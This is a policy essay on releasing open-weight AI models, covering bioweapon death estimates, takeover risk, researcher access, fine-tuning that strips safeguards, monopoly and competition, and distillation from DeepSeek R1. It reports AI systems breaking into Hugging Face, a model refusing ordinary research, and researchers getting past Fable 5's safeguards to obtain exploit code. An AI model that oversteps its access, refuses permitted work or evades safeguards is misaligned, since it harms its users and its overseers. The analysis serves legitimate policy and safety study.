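Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has tried to weigh this benefit against the deaths that a release might cause. He wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. He expects open models that do give amateurs significant help with biological weapons to cause about 100,000 more deaths a year than if nobody published such models and closed ones had good safeguards. He still thinks releasing them would probably do more good than harm, because it would make a later loss of control over AI less likely.

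Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks the open models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Multiplying the two gives a little over 30,000 deaths a year, less than a third of his total. The table shows what would bring the figure to 100,000.

| Added chance of a pandemic per year | Average deaths in each | Expected deaths per year |
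|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 0.33% | 30 million | 100,000 |
| 0.15% | 67 million | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |

A chance of 0.33 per cent is high for "somewhat more than 0.1%", so the average pandemic probably has to be much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt says that pandemic deaths have a heavy tail, in which a few extreme cases push the average far above the typical case. For example, if nine pandemics in ten killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 400 million, the average would be 67 million. The tenth would account for about 60 per cent of the expected deaths, and nobody has data on engineered pandemics of that size. Greenblatt also fears that a well-publicised attack would inspire others, as mass shootings have. He doesn't say how much of the total comes from the heavy tail and how much from copycat attacks.

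One commenter thought 0.1 per cent was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists rarely carry out the cheap and devastating attacks that people can easily think of. Greenblatt agreed that the scarcity of potential bioterrorists greatly reduces the risk, but he didn't think anyone could confidently rule out slightly competent attempts, and a few of those would be enough to justify probabilities this small.

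He assumes that the model gives amateurs significant help and that closed models are well protected. Both assumptions may make a particular release look more dangerous than it is. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found little sign that the models of mid-2025 gave amateurs significant help. And if amateurs can get the same help by tricking a closed model, publishing an open one adds fewer deaths.

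### Why he still thinks release is probably worth it

Greenblatt values the expected deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights are that large. His case for release therefore depends on what happens once AI can do all human intellectual work. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and the expected share of humanity killed by AI, through a takeover or in other ways, at perhaps 20 per cent.

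With eight billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a year of open models reduced this number by one part in 16,000, it would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset the 100,000 deaths the models cause. Someone much more optimistic, who expects AI to kill 1 per cent of humanity, would need a reduction of one part in 800, which is still small. But if open models raised the risk by one part in 16,000, they would cause another 100,000 deaths. So whether they raise or lower the risk of takeover matters more than whether the bioweapons estimate is 30,000 or 100,000.

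Greenblatt thinks the effect is probably good for two reasons. Researchers outside the AI companies could fine-tune the models, study them without refusals and read their activations. Open models would also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He admits that open models could also help outsiders advance AI capabilities, which he thinks is probably bad, and he doesn't try to calculate the net effect.

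The second reason assumes that people who become aware of AI's capabilities will use the extra time to prepare, and it looks weaker after July 2026. Kimi K3 made people in Washington notice how capable AI had become, but the administration responded by trying to make American models more competitive.

Greenblatt does not advocate releasing such models. He calls it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk, and says a company that published one would be acting aggressively unless an impartial body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He also thinks people who worry mainly about loss of control shouldn't campaign against such releases, because they would be putting a lot of political effort into opposing something that probably helps their cause. He would rather they hold companies to their own safety policies and press for better screening of DNA orders,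 since he thinks better screening could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

His view changes for more capable models. He thinks release would probably be bad once models could make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times faster or replicate autonomously (copy themselves to new machines and keep running without human help). He expects much greater danger from models that significantly speed up bioweapons research, and leans against releasing those too, though with less confidence. He would also object to a release that revealed important training methods to rivals who didn't know them. Even then, he isn't sure that campaigning against release would be worthwhile, since he expects most large companies and governments to have stopped publishing by then.

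The OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had some of the skills a model would need to copy itself. If open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, open models would have similar skills between November 2026 and February 2027. Those skills might not be enough for a model to copy itself, but a developer who cites Greenblatt in favour of releasing a model now would first have to test whether it can.

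### Few researchers use the largest models

Another commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models of the time, DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They preferred much smaller ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. If that is typical, a developer could release its small models and keep its largest one closed with little loss to safety research. Small models also become dangerous later than large ones, and developers can filter biology out of a small model's training data without losing many customers, because people who want the full range of abilities usually choose the large model.

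Replies in the same discussion said that people did use 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and predicted that they would move to somewhat bigger ones. Better tools should make this easier. But according to one reply, there was also a substantial chance that further open models would end up "basically not mattering".

Dong and colleagues' count is consistent with both sides' arguments. Half of the open models whose size they could identify had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Models with 7 billion parameters appeared in 12,198 papers and models with 70 billion in 4,605, so many papers use the larger size too. DeepSeek's models of all sizes appeared in 3,815. Use of models above 70 billion parameters was concentrated in fewer institutions, presumably because they are expensive to run. These papers cover language technology in general, and safety researchers may choose differently, though the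 probe studies described above also used small and medium-sized models.

Casper and colleagues cite two safety studies that the release of R1 made possible. The better argument for releasing large models is that small ones may not have the faults that matter most. A model with 8 billion parameters may be too weak to carry out a serious deception, and a probe that works on it may fail on a stronger model. If so, researchers need access to a model near the frontier, even if only a few of them can afford to use it.

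### Does safety research gain more than capabilities?

The weights that help safety researchers also help people who want to make AI more capable. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model. Intology, a startup that wants to automate research and development, scored 44.7 per cent with its software Locus running on Anthropic's Opus 5, compared with 34.1 per cent for Opus 5 without Locus. Given more computing power, Locus trained models that beat Alibaba's own version of Qwen3-1.7B. Open weights therefore give a startup models to practise on as it tries to automate AI research, the development that worried the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

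Many people who favour openness see no conflict between safety and innovation. Lambert cites the two together as a reason to build open models. James Landay, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, wants models that researchers can "trust", "improve" and build on. Someone who fears acceleration would treat trusting a model and improving it as different goals, and would care which one a release helps more.

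In the earlier example, with 60 months of capabilities work and 48 months of safety work ahead, even a small speed-up in capabilities work narrows the 12-month margin unless safety work speeds up by at least 1.25 times as much (60/48). If a release makes capabilities work 2 per cent faster, safety work has to become about 2.5 per cent faster to keep the margin at 12 months. If safety work becomes 5 per cent faster, the margin grows to 13.1 months, and if it becomes only 1 per cent faster, the margin shrinks to 11.3 months.

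There is good reason to expect safety research to gain more from open weights than the rest of AI research does, because the leading AI companies have their own models and university teams can't afford to train anything similar. Bostrom argued that openness helps safety research less than it helps the rest of AI, but his argument was about ideas, which safety researchers already published freely, so it does not carry over to weights. But far more people outside the companies work on making AI useful than on making it safe. Dong and colleagues found an open-weight model in 53.6 per cent of language-technology papers since 2023. If even a little of that work reaches the frontier companies, it could outweigh the gain to safety.

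Nobody has measured either speed-up well. Greenblatt writes only that safety research "somewhat differentially benefits" from open models, which may or may not mean 1.25 times as much. The ratio is probably best for small models, because many safety researchers use them and a frontier company has little to learn from them. It is probably worse for a frontier release, which fewer safety researchers can afford to run and which rival developers would study closely. So openness may well offset part of the acceleration hazard for small models, but the evidence doesn't support that claim for the largest ones.

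### White-box access without publication

Greenblatt accepts that open models would be much less valuable if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed ones. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) had already investigated what kinds of access such researchers would need. For the most capable models, Özcan and colleagues propose letting only vetted researchers download the weights, or giving them a secure environment where they can work with the model without handling the weights.

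Letting researchers study a model in a secure environment is safer than letting them download it. Mowshowitz, who thinks white-box access can be a better trade-off than publication, warns against repeating what happened with Llama 1, which leaked in 2023 after Meta gave researchers download links. A secure environment still carries some risk, because someone might misuse fine-tuning or learn the company's secrets. But a commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, argued that companies already take this risk with their own staff, and that admitting a fifth as many outsiders as they have employees with access wouldn't raise it much.

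White-box access can be better than publication even if it lacks some of the benefits, because it gives little help to rival laboratories. If publishing a model sped up safety work by 5 per cent and capabilities work by 2 per cent, it might leave 13.1 months to react. White-box access that sped up safety work by 3 per cent, without speeding up capabilities work, would leave 13.4 months. It would also keep the model away from would-be bioterrorists.

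But researchers have reasons to distrust access that depends on a company. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its fine-tuning service to new customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it shut out customers who hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop the rest from starting new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI also plans to shut off access on 11 December 2026 to o3, the closed model that Wallace and colleagues compared with gpt-oss before gpt-oss was released. People who downloaded gpt-oss will still be able to run it.

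Access can also be too limited to be useful. The *Model access for third-parties* post predicted that safeguards wouldn't hinder researchers much, but several commenters said they already did. One reported that cybersecurity safeguards had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems, and another that Anthropic's Fable had refused to help with ordinary strategy research. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without safeguards to evaluate, but Apollo, another group that tests models, had no access to a version of Fable without its restrictions on AI research.

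Depending on companies for access may even make evaluators less outspoken. One commenter thought METR had good reason not to reveal any special access, since other groups would then pester the companies for the same, and outsiders were relying "solely on their goodwill". Others were alarmed that an independent evaluator might not disclose that it lacked access to a model the public was already using. Someone who has downloaded an open model can criticise its developer without risking their access to the model.

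*Beyond Release* (2025) points out that a company that chooses researchers by their expertise may also miss people whose contribution it didn't foresee. White-box access can't fully solve this problem, but contracts could solve some of the others. A company could promise to keep a research copy of each model unchanged for ten years and to let researchers publish criticism without asking permission. A public body such as AISI could decide who gets access. With terms like these, and small open models for everyone else, safety researchers would probably get most of what a frontier release offers. Without them, Greenblatt's argument for publishing is stronger.

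### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

The benefits of most safety research offset the misuse hazard without reducing it. A better probe for deception, for example, doesn't stop anyone from making a weapon. Research on tamper resistance could reduce the hazard if it produced safeguards that survive fine-tuning of a published model, because attackers would then be less likely to succeed.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They listed terms from biology papers relevant to weapons, and their strictest filter removed every training document containing at least two of those terms, about 8 per cent of the main dataset. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but much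 worse on harmless questions used to gauge knowledge of biological weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The models resisted, whereas attackers can usually undo, within several hundred steps, safeguards that developers add after the main training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A second kind of safeguard helped with that, but no combination the team tested withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also supplied such information. The fine-tuning took less than a day on two chips, and an attacker with the million-dollar budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined could afford far more.

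Later work has questioned even the partial success. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the filtered models' resistance came from how the team represented the models' parameters, not from the missing data. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that inventors of safeguards often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred. Casper and colleagues, who include two of the leaders of *Deep Ignorance*, accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make undoing it laborious. They also note that filtering did not work for gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as refusing harmful requests.

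Making an attack take more work could still save many lives. Greenblatt guesses that filtering virology out of a model's training data, or making the model forget it, might cut the risk to a half or a third. His estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year would then fall to between 33,000 and 50,000. The reduction depends on developers using the safeguard and on attackers not already having an equally capable model without it.

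*Deep Ignorance* didn't require a published frontier model either. The team copied the design of Pythia, a small model that EleutherAI had released with its data and code. They trained on a public dataset and used Llama 3.3 70B to compile their list of terms. Their work is a better argument for sharing data, code and modest models than for publishing the weights of the most capable models.

Filtering is also a poor safeguard against hacking, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. If Z.ai had filtered out GLM-5.3's skill at finding software flaws, it would have denied that skill to a hospital's security team as well as to criminals.

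## Does openness prevent monopoly, and what does competition do to the pace?

A safety researcher who needs OpenAI's permission to study a model depends on one company's goodwill, and so does a business or government that builds on a closed model. Advocates of open weights say that publishing them keeps this dependence from growing into a monopoly. They use "monopoly" for three worries: that a few providers will overcharge and trap their customers, that a single failure or order will stop everyone's work at once, and that a few companies or states will gain political power that nobody can check. Open weights help a good deal with prices and failures, but much less with political power. Competition can also add to the acceleration hazard, because companies that fear their rivals find it harder to slow down.

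### Prices and lock-in

When a developer publishes weights under a permissive licence, any company with suitable machines can sell access to the same model. Those companies have to compete on price, which should fall towards the cost of running the model. Customers can also switch hosts and take their fine-tuned versions with them, whereas a customer who has built on a closed model may have to start again. Microsoft and its co-signatories add that organisations could save the most expensive models for "genuine frontier problems" and use cheap, specialised ones for everything else. The president of Replit told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

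Prices have fallen. Gomes cites a finding that a system as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper to run between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30 per cent a year, which would only halve the price over those 23 months. More efficient models and thinner profit margins probably explain most of the remaining factor of 140, but closed developers made their models more efficient too, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from openness. It is also hard to tell how much openness contributed to a more recent cut. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a fifth less than for Fable 5.1. The company may have cut the price to compete with cheap rivals, or because the new model costs less to run.

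Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* cites a Mozilla report which found that 79 per cent of developers build with open models, and that these models do about a third of the work but bring in only 4 per cent of the money. If these figures are exact, a unit of work on an open model earns a twelfth of what it earns on a closed one. The gap may exist partly because people give open models easier tasks. The figures suggest that open models offer a cheap alternative for routine work, while customers with harder problems keep paying the closed companies.

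The market for open models has become less concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which researchers at Hugging Face helped write, covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their early dominance to unaffiliated developers, community groups and, by 2025, Chinese companies. Newcomers can evidently win users of open models, but downloads bring in no revenue, so this is weak evidence about the paid market.

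Prices also depend on whether the licence lets hosts compete. Lambert compared recent licences in his Harvard lecture.

| Model | Main commercial terms |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 | MIT licence: anyone may use, change and sell the model |
| Qwen, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 licence: much the same freedom |
| Kimi K3, Meta's Muse Spark Open | Companies that sell access need a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue |
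| MiniMax M3 | Separate agreement above $20 million in revenue a year |
| GLM-5.3 | Security review above $10 billion in revenue |

A hospital that runs Kimi K3 for its own staff can ignore the revenue limit, but the large hosting companies best placed to undercut Moonshot can't. The limit lets Moonshot set a price for competing with it, which restores some of the pricing power that openness is supposed to remove. Some developers have loosened their terms and others have tightened them. Google reserved the right to restrict the use of early Gemma models remotely but gave Gemma 4 a permissive licence, while Z.ai added its condition between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, about two months apart. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms. A customer who dislikes Z.ai's new terms can stay with GLM-5.2, though it will give them less bargaining power as it ages.

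### The day Fable 5 disappeared

The coalition also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. For example, on 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for trusted security partners with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

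The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their method got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including one from Moonshot's open Kimi family, could write the same code. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

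In return, Anthropic promised to watch for security problems, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. According to Cyber Security News (2026), officials kept the right to bring the controls back.

This is good evidence for openness. Anthropic's customers lost the model overnight, however well they had planned, while anyone running an open model on their own machines lost nothing. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that the British government responded by starting to assess how losing American models would affect the country. Its answer includes a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, which makes sense because a country with weights but no chips would still depend on somebody else's data centre.

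Competition among closed companies gives some of the same protection. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available, so customers could switch to one of those if their software allowed it. They would have had no such choice if the government had sent the same order to every American company.

Open weights can also cause many systems to fail in the same way. Bostrom warned in 2017 that AI systems built from the same template might all contain the same flaw, and that openness makes it easier for different laboratories to use the same code. If 10,000 companies build on one free model, a hidden fault in it threatens all of them, and no provider can fix it for everyone at once. Having several different models protects against this, and open release encourages such variety but doesn't guarantee it.

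The suspension also shows that a government would lose a way to limit misuse if weights were public. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported trick more than 99 per cent of the time, and applied it to every user when the model came back. If the trick had been dangerous and Fable 5's weights had been public, officials could not have withdrawn the model. The power to withdraw a model quickly puts customers at risk but also protects against misuse, so anyone who cites June 2026 in favour of publishing weights has to accept losing that protection.

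### Who holds the chips

Some advocates care less about prices and outages than about who gets to decide. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) argues that a company that controls access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the technology's governor as well as its builder. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that many people who run the leading laboratories are thoughtful. But "good intentions are not a governance system", he writes, and democracy rests on distrust of concentrated power. Sacks wrote more bluntly in August that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

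The strongest political argument for open models concerns what people could do if those in charge turned against them. A newspaper or an opposition party that runs its own model can keep working when an AI company changes its terms or a minister puts pressure on the company. In June, one government used just a letter to cut off every foreigner's access to the most capable public model.

Access to a model gives people only limited power, though. In 2023 the governance researcher Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues pointed out that people who talk of "democratising" AI may want more people to use it, help build it, share its profits or have a say in how society governs it. Publishing weights helps most with use and development, but it doesn't give people who download a model a vote on what its developer trains next.

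Computing power is a larger obstacle. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2024 that open models leave control of it untouched. Amodei has very different interests but holds a milder version of that view. In an August post that The Code archived, he wrote that open weights help somewhat but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", which he thought were roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the companies that supply hardware. His own company is one of those laboratories, but an estimate cited by Gomes supports him. It gives the United States about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent, which leaves a tenth for everybody else.

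Running a large open model takes a lot of hardware, even for someone who never trains one. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, had a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs 13 chips just to hold the model. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces that to seven, usually with some loss of quality. A school or small newspaper that wants a model in Kimi K3's class will probably rent one from a company with a data centre. It will then still depend on a provider, though it can choose which one.

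Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that spreading power over models could strengthen Nvidia, the company with the most power over hardware. If many firms train and run models, none may be strong enough to develop its own chips, and all of them will buy from Nvidia. Artzi still counts less concentrated power among the good arguments for openness, along with a variety of models, which might keep people from settling into a single way of thinking.

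Bostrom expected hardware to matter more in an open world, because once everyone has the same algorithms, computing power becomes one of the main differences between competitors. Influence over AI would then roughly follow existing wealth and political power. He didn't think this was obviously bad, since someone might prefer it to rule by whichever company happened to make a decisive discovery. But he also described a case where openness has the opposite effect. If hardware is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a handful of people can add that idea to everyone else's published work and take control of the future.

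A promise of openness is also hard to rely on. Bostrom noted that a developer could publish freely in the early years and stop when AI became dangerous, which would bring many of the benefits of openness at less risk. But if a developer can stop publishing at any time, its openness now doesn't guarantee that it won't hold a monopoly later. OpenAI planned in its first years to become less open, and Meta has reserved the right to choose what it releases. The promise is least reliable for the powerful systems that people most fear one developer will monopolize.

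### Abuse from above and misuse from outside

If openness did spread power as its supporters hope, it would reduce some misuse. A dominant AI company might manipulate its users or help a government watch its citizens. With more competition, users could switch to rivals, and critics with their own models could investigate the company's conduct. In the misuse chain, this would lower the company's chance of success (*p*) and the damage it could do (*D*).

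Putting AI in many hands, as Altman proposed in 2015, may restrain a would-be tyrant who fears a rival. But people who want to withhold weights usually worry about those with no power over AI at present, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist. Spreading the technology does not reduce that danger and may increase the number of people who try to cause harm (*N*). Bostrom imagined a future in which anybody could cheaply engineer a microorganism that devastates the environment, while protection against it remained extremely expensive. With many independent actors, he expected somebody to release it eventually, whether by accident, for blackmail or in a war.

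Even abuse of power is something openness can only partly prevent, because an authoritarian state can train a dangerous model in secret, as Amodei fears, whatever other people publish. Open models might help its victims protect their computers, but they would not take the secret model away or reveal that it exists. In Anthropic's reply to the coalition, Amodei therefore hopes to prevent this with export controls on chips, because he thinks China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American hardware. If he is right, export controls would do more than open weights to prevent that monopoly. They would also leave more power in American hands, which may not reassure people who lost access to Fable 5 in June.

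The monopoly argument thus partly answers the fear that a dominant company will abuse its position. Preventing a monopoly would also be a serious benefit to weigh against the risk of attacks by outsiders, since a lasting tyranny could be as bad as almost any attack.

### Bostrom's case against a closer race

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said "intense competitive pressure" keeps the companies from slowing down alone, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The coalition wants policymakers to encourage competition because it "spurs innovation". The two groups largely agree that competition speeds up AI development but disagree about whether that is welcome.

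In Bostrom's analysis, the leader in a close race loses both the chance to pause and the option of using a safe design that performs worse. He gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A coalition with a long lead could accept that slowdown for a while, perhaps long enough to negotiate rules for everyone, but a company whose rivals were a few weeks behind could not.

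The number of rivals matters, as well as the distance between them. Bostrom expected a large enough pool to contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Suppose each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of being that reckless. The chance of at least one reckless team is then 41 per cent among five developers and 88 per cent among 20. Real developers copy each other's habits, so these numbers are only illustrative.

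Bostrom found considerations on the other side too. A norm of openness might build goodwill, and developers who believe they will share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners. He doubted that many AI systems of similar strength would keep each other in check, as some people hope, and remarked that having many competing humans had done little for the other hominid species. On balance he thought a closer race made AI harder to control. Although a closer race would make capture by a small group less likely, he also judged its political effects bad for humanity's survival, because a divided world might be unable to agree on anything important.

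AI companies can slow down even when they have rivals. According to Kahn, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its systems broke into Hugging Face, and in mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold. But the company had just had a very public accident, and an unreleased model counted as a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. Pausing for two weeks after an accident is also much easier than testing for six months when nothing has gone wrong.

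OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete fiercely even if nobody published weights, so openness isn't the only cause of the race. It does add many competitors a few months behind them. AISI put the lag of open models in hacking at four to seven months, so a company that stopped for six months might find a free model roughly level with its own in that area. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone, and that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap.

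### Could free models starve the frontier?

Free competitors might also slow the leaders down. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and companies pay for it partly with revenue and partly with money from investors who expect profits. If anyone can use a nearly as good model for the cost of running it, the leader may have less to spend on its next one.

A monopoly overcharges people today, but the prospect of monopoly profits gives firms a reason to invent, a trade-off Bostrom traces to Joseph Schumpeter in 1942. A general rule that forced AI developers to be open might therefore reduce research spending, but it would also save researchers from duplicating each other's work. Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. He thought a single developer's voluntary decision to publish was more likely to speed up progress, because it leaves other firms free to profit from their secrets.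 But he also cites an economic model by Saint-Paul in which a philanthropist's free inventions crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an open rival could affect a company's research budget. The company earns $60 billion a year and spends $25 billion running its models for customers, which leaves $35 billion for research. The rival forces it to cut prices by 20 per cent. If use stays the same, revenue falls to $48 billion and the research budget to $23 billion, a loss of about a third. But cheaper AI attracts more use. If use grows by 52 per cent, revenue is about $73 billion, running costs are $38 billion, and the research budget is back to about $35 billion. If use grows more than that, the company has more for research than before the rival appeared.

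The evidence so far suggests that revenue from frontier models is still growing. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, up from $47 billion in May and more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3 between May and August, but one month is too short to judge its effect, and Anthropic might have grown faster without open models. Still, strong open models had been available for well over a year by then, and they hadn't stopped Anthropic's revenue from growing.

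Some of the money also comes from firms that gain when models are cheap, such as Nvidia. Forlini reports that in July Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and gave it access to ten times more computing power. If free models reduced the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, chipmakers would still have a reason to fund frontier research.

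Even if open models did cut deeply into the leaders' profits, the world would not necessarily be safer. The earlier example had 60 months of capabilities work and 48 of safety work ahead. If lower profits slow both by 10 per cent, the time left to react grows from 12 months to 13.3. But if openness also cuts the leader's advantage over its nearest rival from six months to two, the leader can pause for only two months before someone overtakes it, and the extra 1.3 months are useful only if all the developers agree to use them.

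### When slowing down looks like collusion

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The suit may fail because public statements are very different from a secret deal. But the subscribers' complaint has some basis, since competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less. If four carmakers promised each other to delay better engines for a year, their customers would have grounds to sue. A promise among AI companies to delay better models looks similar from the outside, and it could protect their profits whether or not they sincerely fear loss of control. Yet each company needs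 some assurance that the others will slow down too, because it will fall behind if it slows down alone.

More competitors make such a promise harder to keep, and so less dangerous to customers, but they also make a well-meant slowdown harder to arrange. A policy that completely prevented collusion among AI developers would remove one of the ways they might pace themselves.

Governments can avoid much of the conflict by setting the pace themselves, because companies that follow a public rule have not made a private agreement. The employees asked for government action, and Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who replied to the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed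 guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

Sacks suspects that rules of this kind would end competition anyway, because only a company like Anthropic could easily comply with them. Amodei replies that the proposals he supports often exempt smaller firms, and that slowing only the very best models would hurt the leading laboratories and help their challengers, including developers of open models. That is a fair answer to the charge of monopoly, but it also means that the challengers would catch up. More companies would be near the front, and any lead would be smaller, leaving less time for safety work. The limit would avoid the close race that Bostrom feared only if it applied to each challenger as it reached the same level, and a developer that had already published its weights could not enforce the limit on people who had downloaded them.

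## Do released weights and methods speed up frontier AI?

A limit on the pace of frontier development would achieve little if anyone with downloaded weights could continue from where the leaders stopped. Most people who download a model can't do that because they lack the chips and staff, but some companies and governments have both. A release could help them by showing how the developer trained the model, by giving them a model to build on or learn from, and, if the model is good enough, by helping with the research itself.

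A release can help somebody without speeding up the frontier. In the acceleration chain, *C* is the number of months until the first laboratory reaches a dangerous level of AI capability. A release that helps the laboratory in tenth place leaves *C* unchanged unless that laboratory overtakes the leaders, the leaders also learn from the release, or the leaders speed up because their rivals are closer.

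### What other laboratories took from DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had been selling such a model, o1, since September 2024, but had kept its training method secret. DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that let people train other models on R1's answers, and published a paper describing its training method.

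The method was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave a base model problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempted each problem several times, and DeepSeek adjusted its weights to make the better attempts more likely. An early version called R1-Zero learned this way without worked examples, and its score on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The paper also described two more complicated approaches that had failed, which could save a rival from trying them.

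The French company Mistral used DeepSeek's method without its weights. To make its first reasoning model, Magistral Medium, Mistral applied a modified version of DeepSeek's training algorithm to its own base model and used none of R1's answers. This training raised the model's score on the same competition from about 27 to 74 per cent. Mistral still needed a good base model, plenty of chips and engineers who could make the algorithm work at scale.

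Other developers trained models on R1's answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek showed how well this worked by training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6 per cent on the competition, while the same base model scored 47 per cent after learning by trial and error. Nvidia shrank Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B, trained it on R1's answers and then improved it further with DeepSeek's algorithm. The resulting model beat R1 on a test of graduate-level science.

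Nvidia's model shows that a student can outperform its teacher, but the teacher wasn't clearly ahead of o1. DeepSeek warned in its paper that going beyond existing limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training it had described. A company that distils a model gets most of the way to that model's performance cheaply, but then has to pay for further progress itself.

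A published base model also saves a start-up far more than it saves a frontier lab. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, excluding earlier experiments. A start-up that downloads the base model therefore avoids about 95 per cent of the combined cost. OpenAI gains almost nothing, because it already has base models at least as good and $6 million is a small sum for it.

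There is less evidence that the leaders learned much from R1. Amodei wrote that month that DeepSeek had essentially replicated o1, and that the efficiency improvements in its base model were the more interesting innovations. Mark Chen of OpenAI said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Both men had a commercial reason to play down a rival's achievement, but o1 did come before R1. The Information reported that Meta, which had a great deal of computing power but weaker models than the leaders, set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had kept its costs so low. As far as anyone has shown, R1 helped companies behind the frontier much more than those at it.

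### An open model as a research assistant

The third route was barely available in 2025, because a model has to be very good before it can speed up a skilled researcher by writing the code for an experiment, watching the run and looking for mistakes in the results. In trials of Locus, a system from the start-up Intology, a closed model did this work to try to improve Qwen, an open model.

An open model that could do an AI researcher's work would be most useful to people who can't get a closed one for that purpose, such as a Chinese laboratory that can't officially buy Claude or a company whose requests run into Fable 5's limits on AI research. OpenAI and Google would gain less, since they can use their own models without restrictions.

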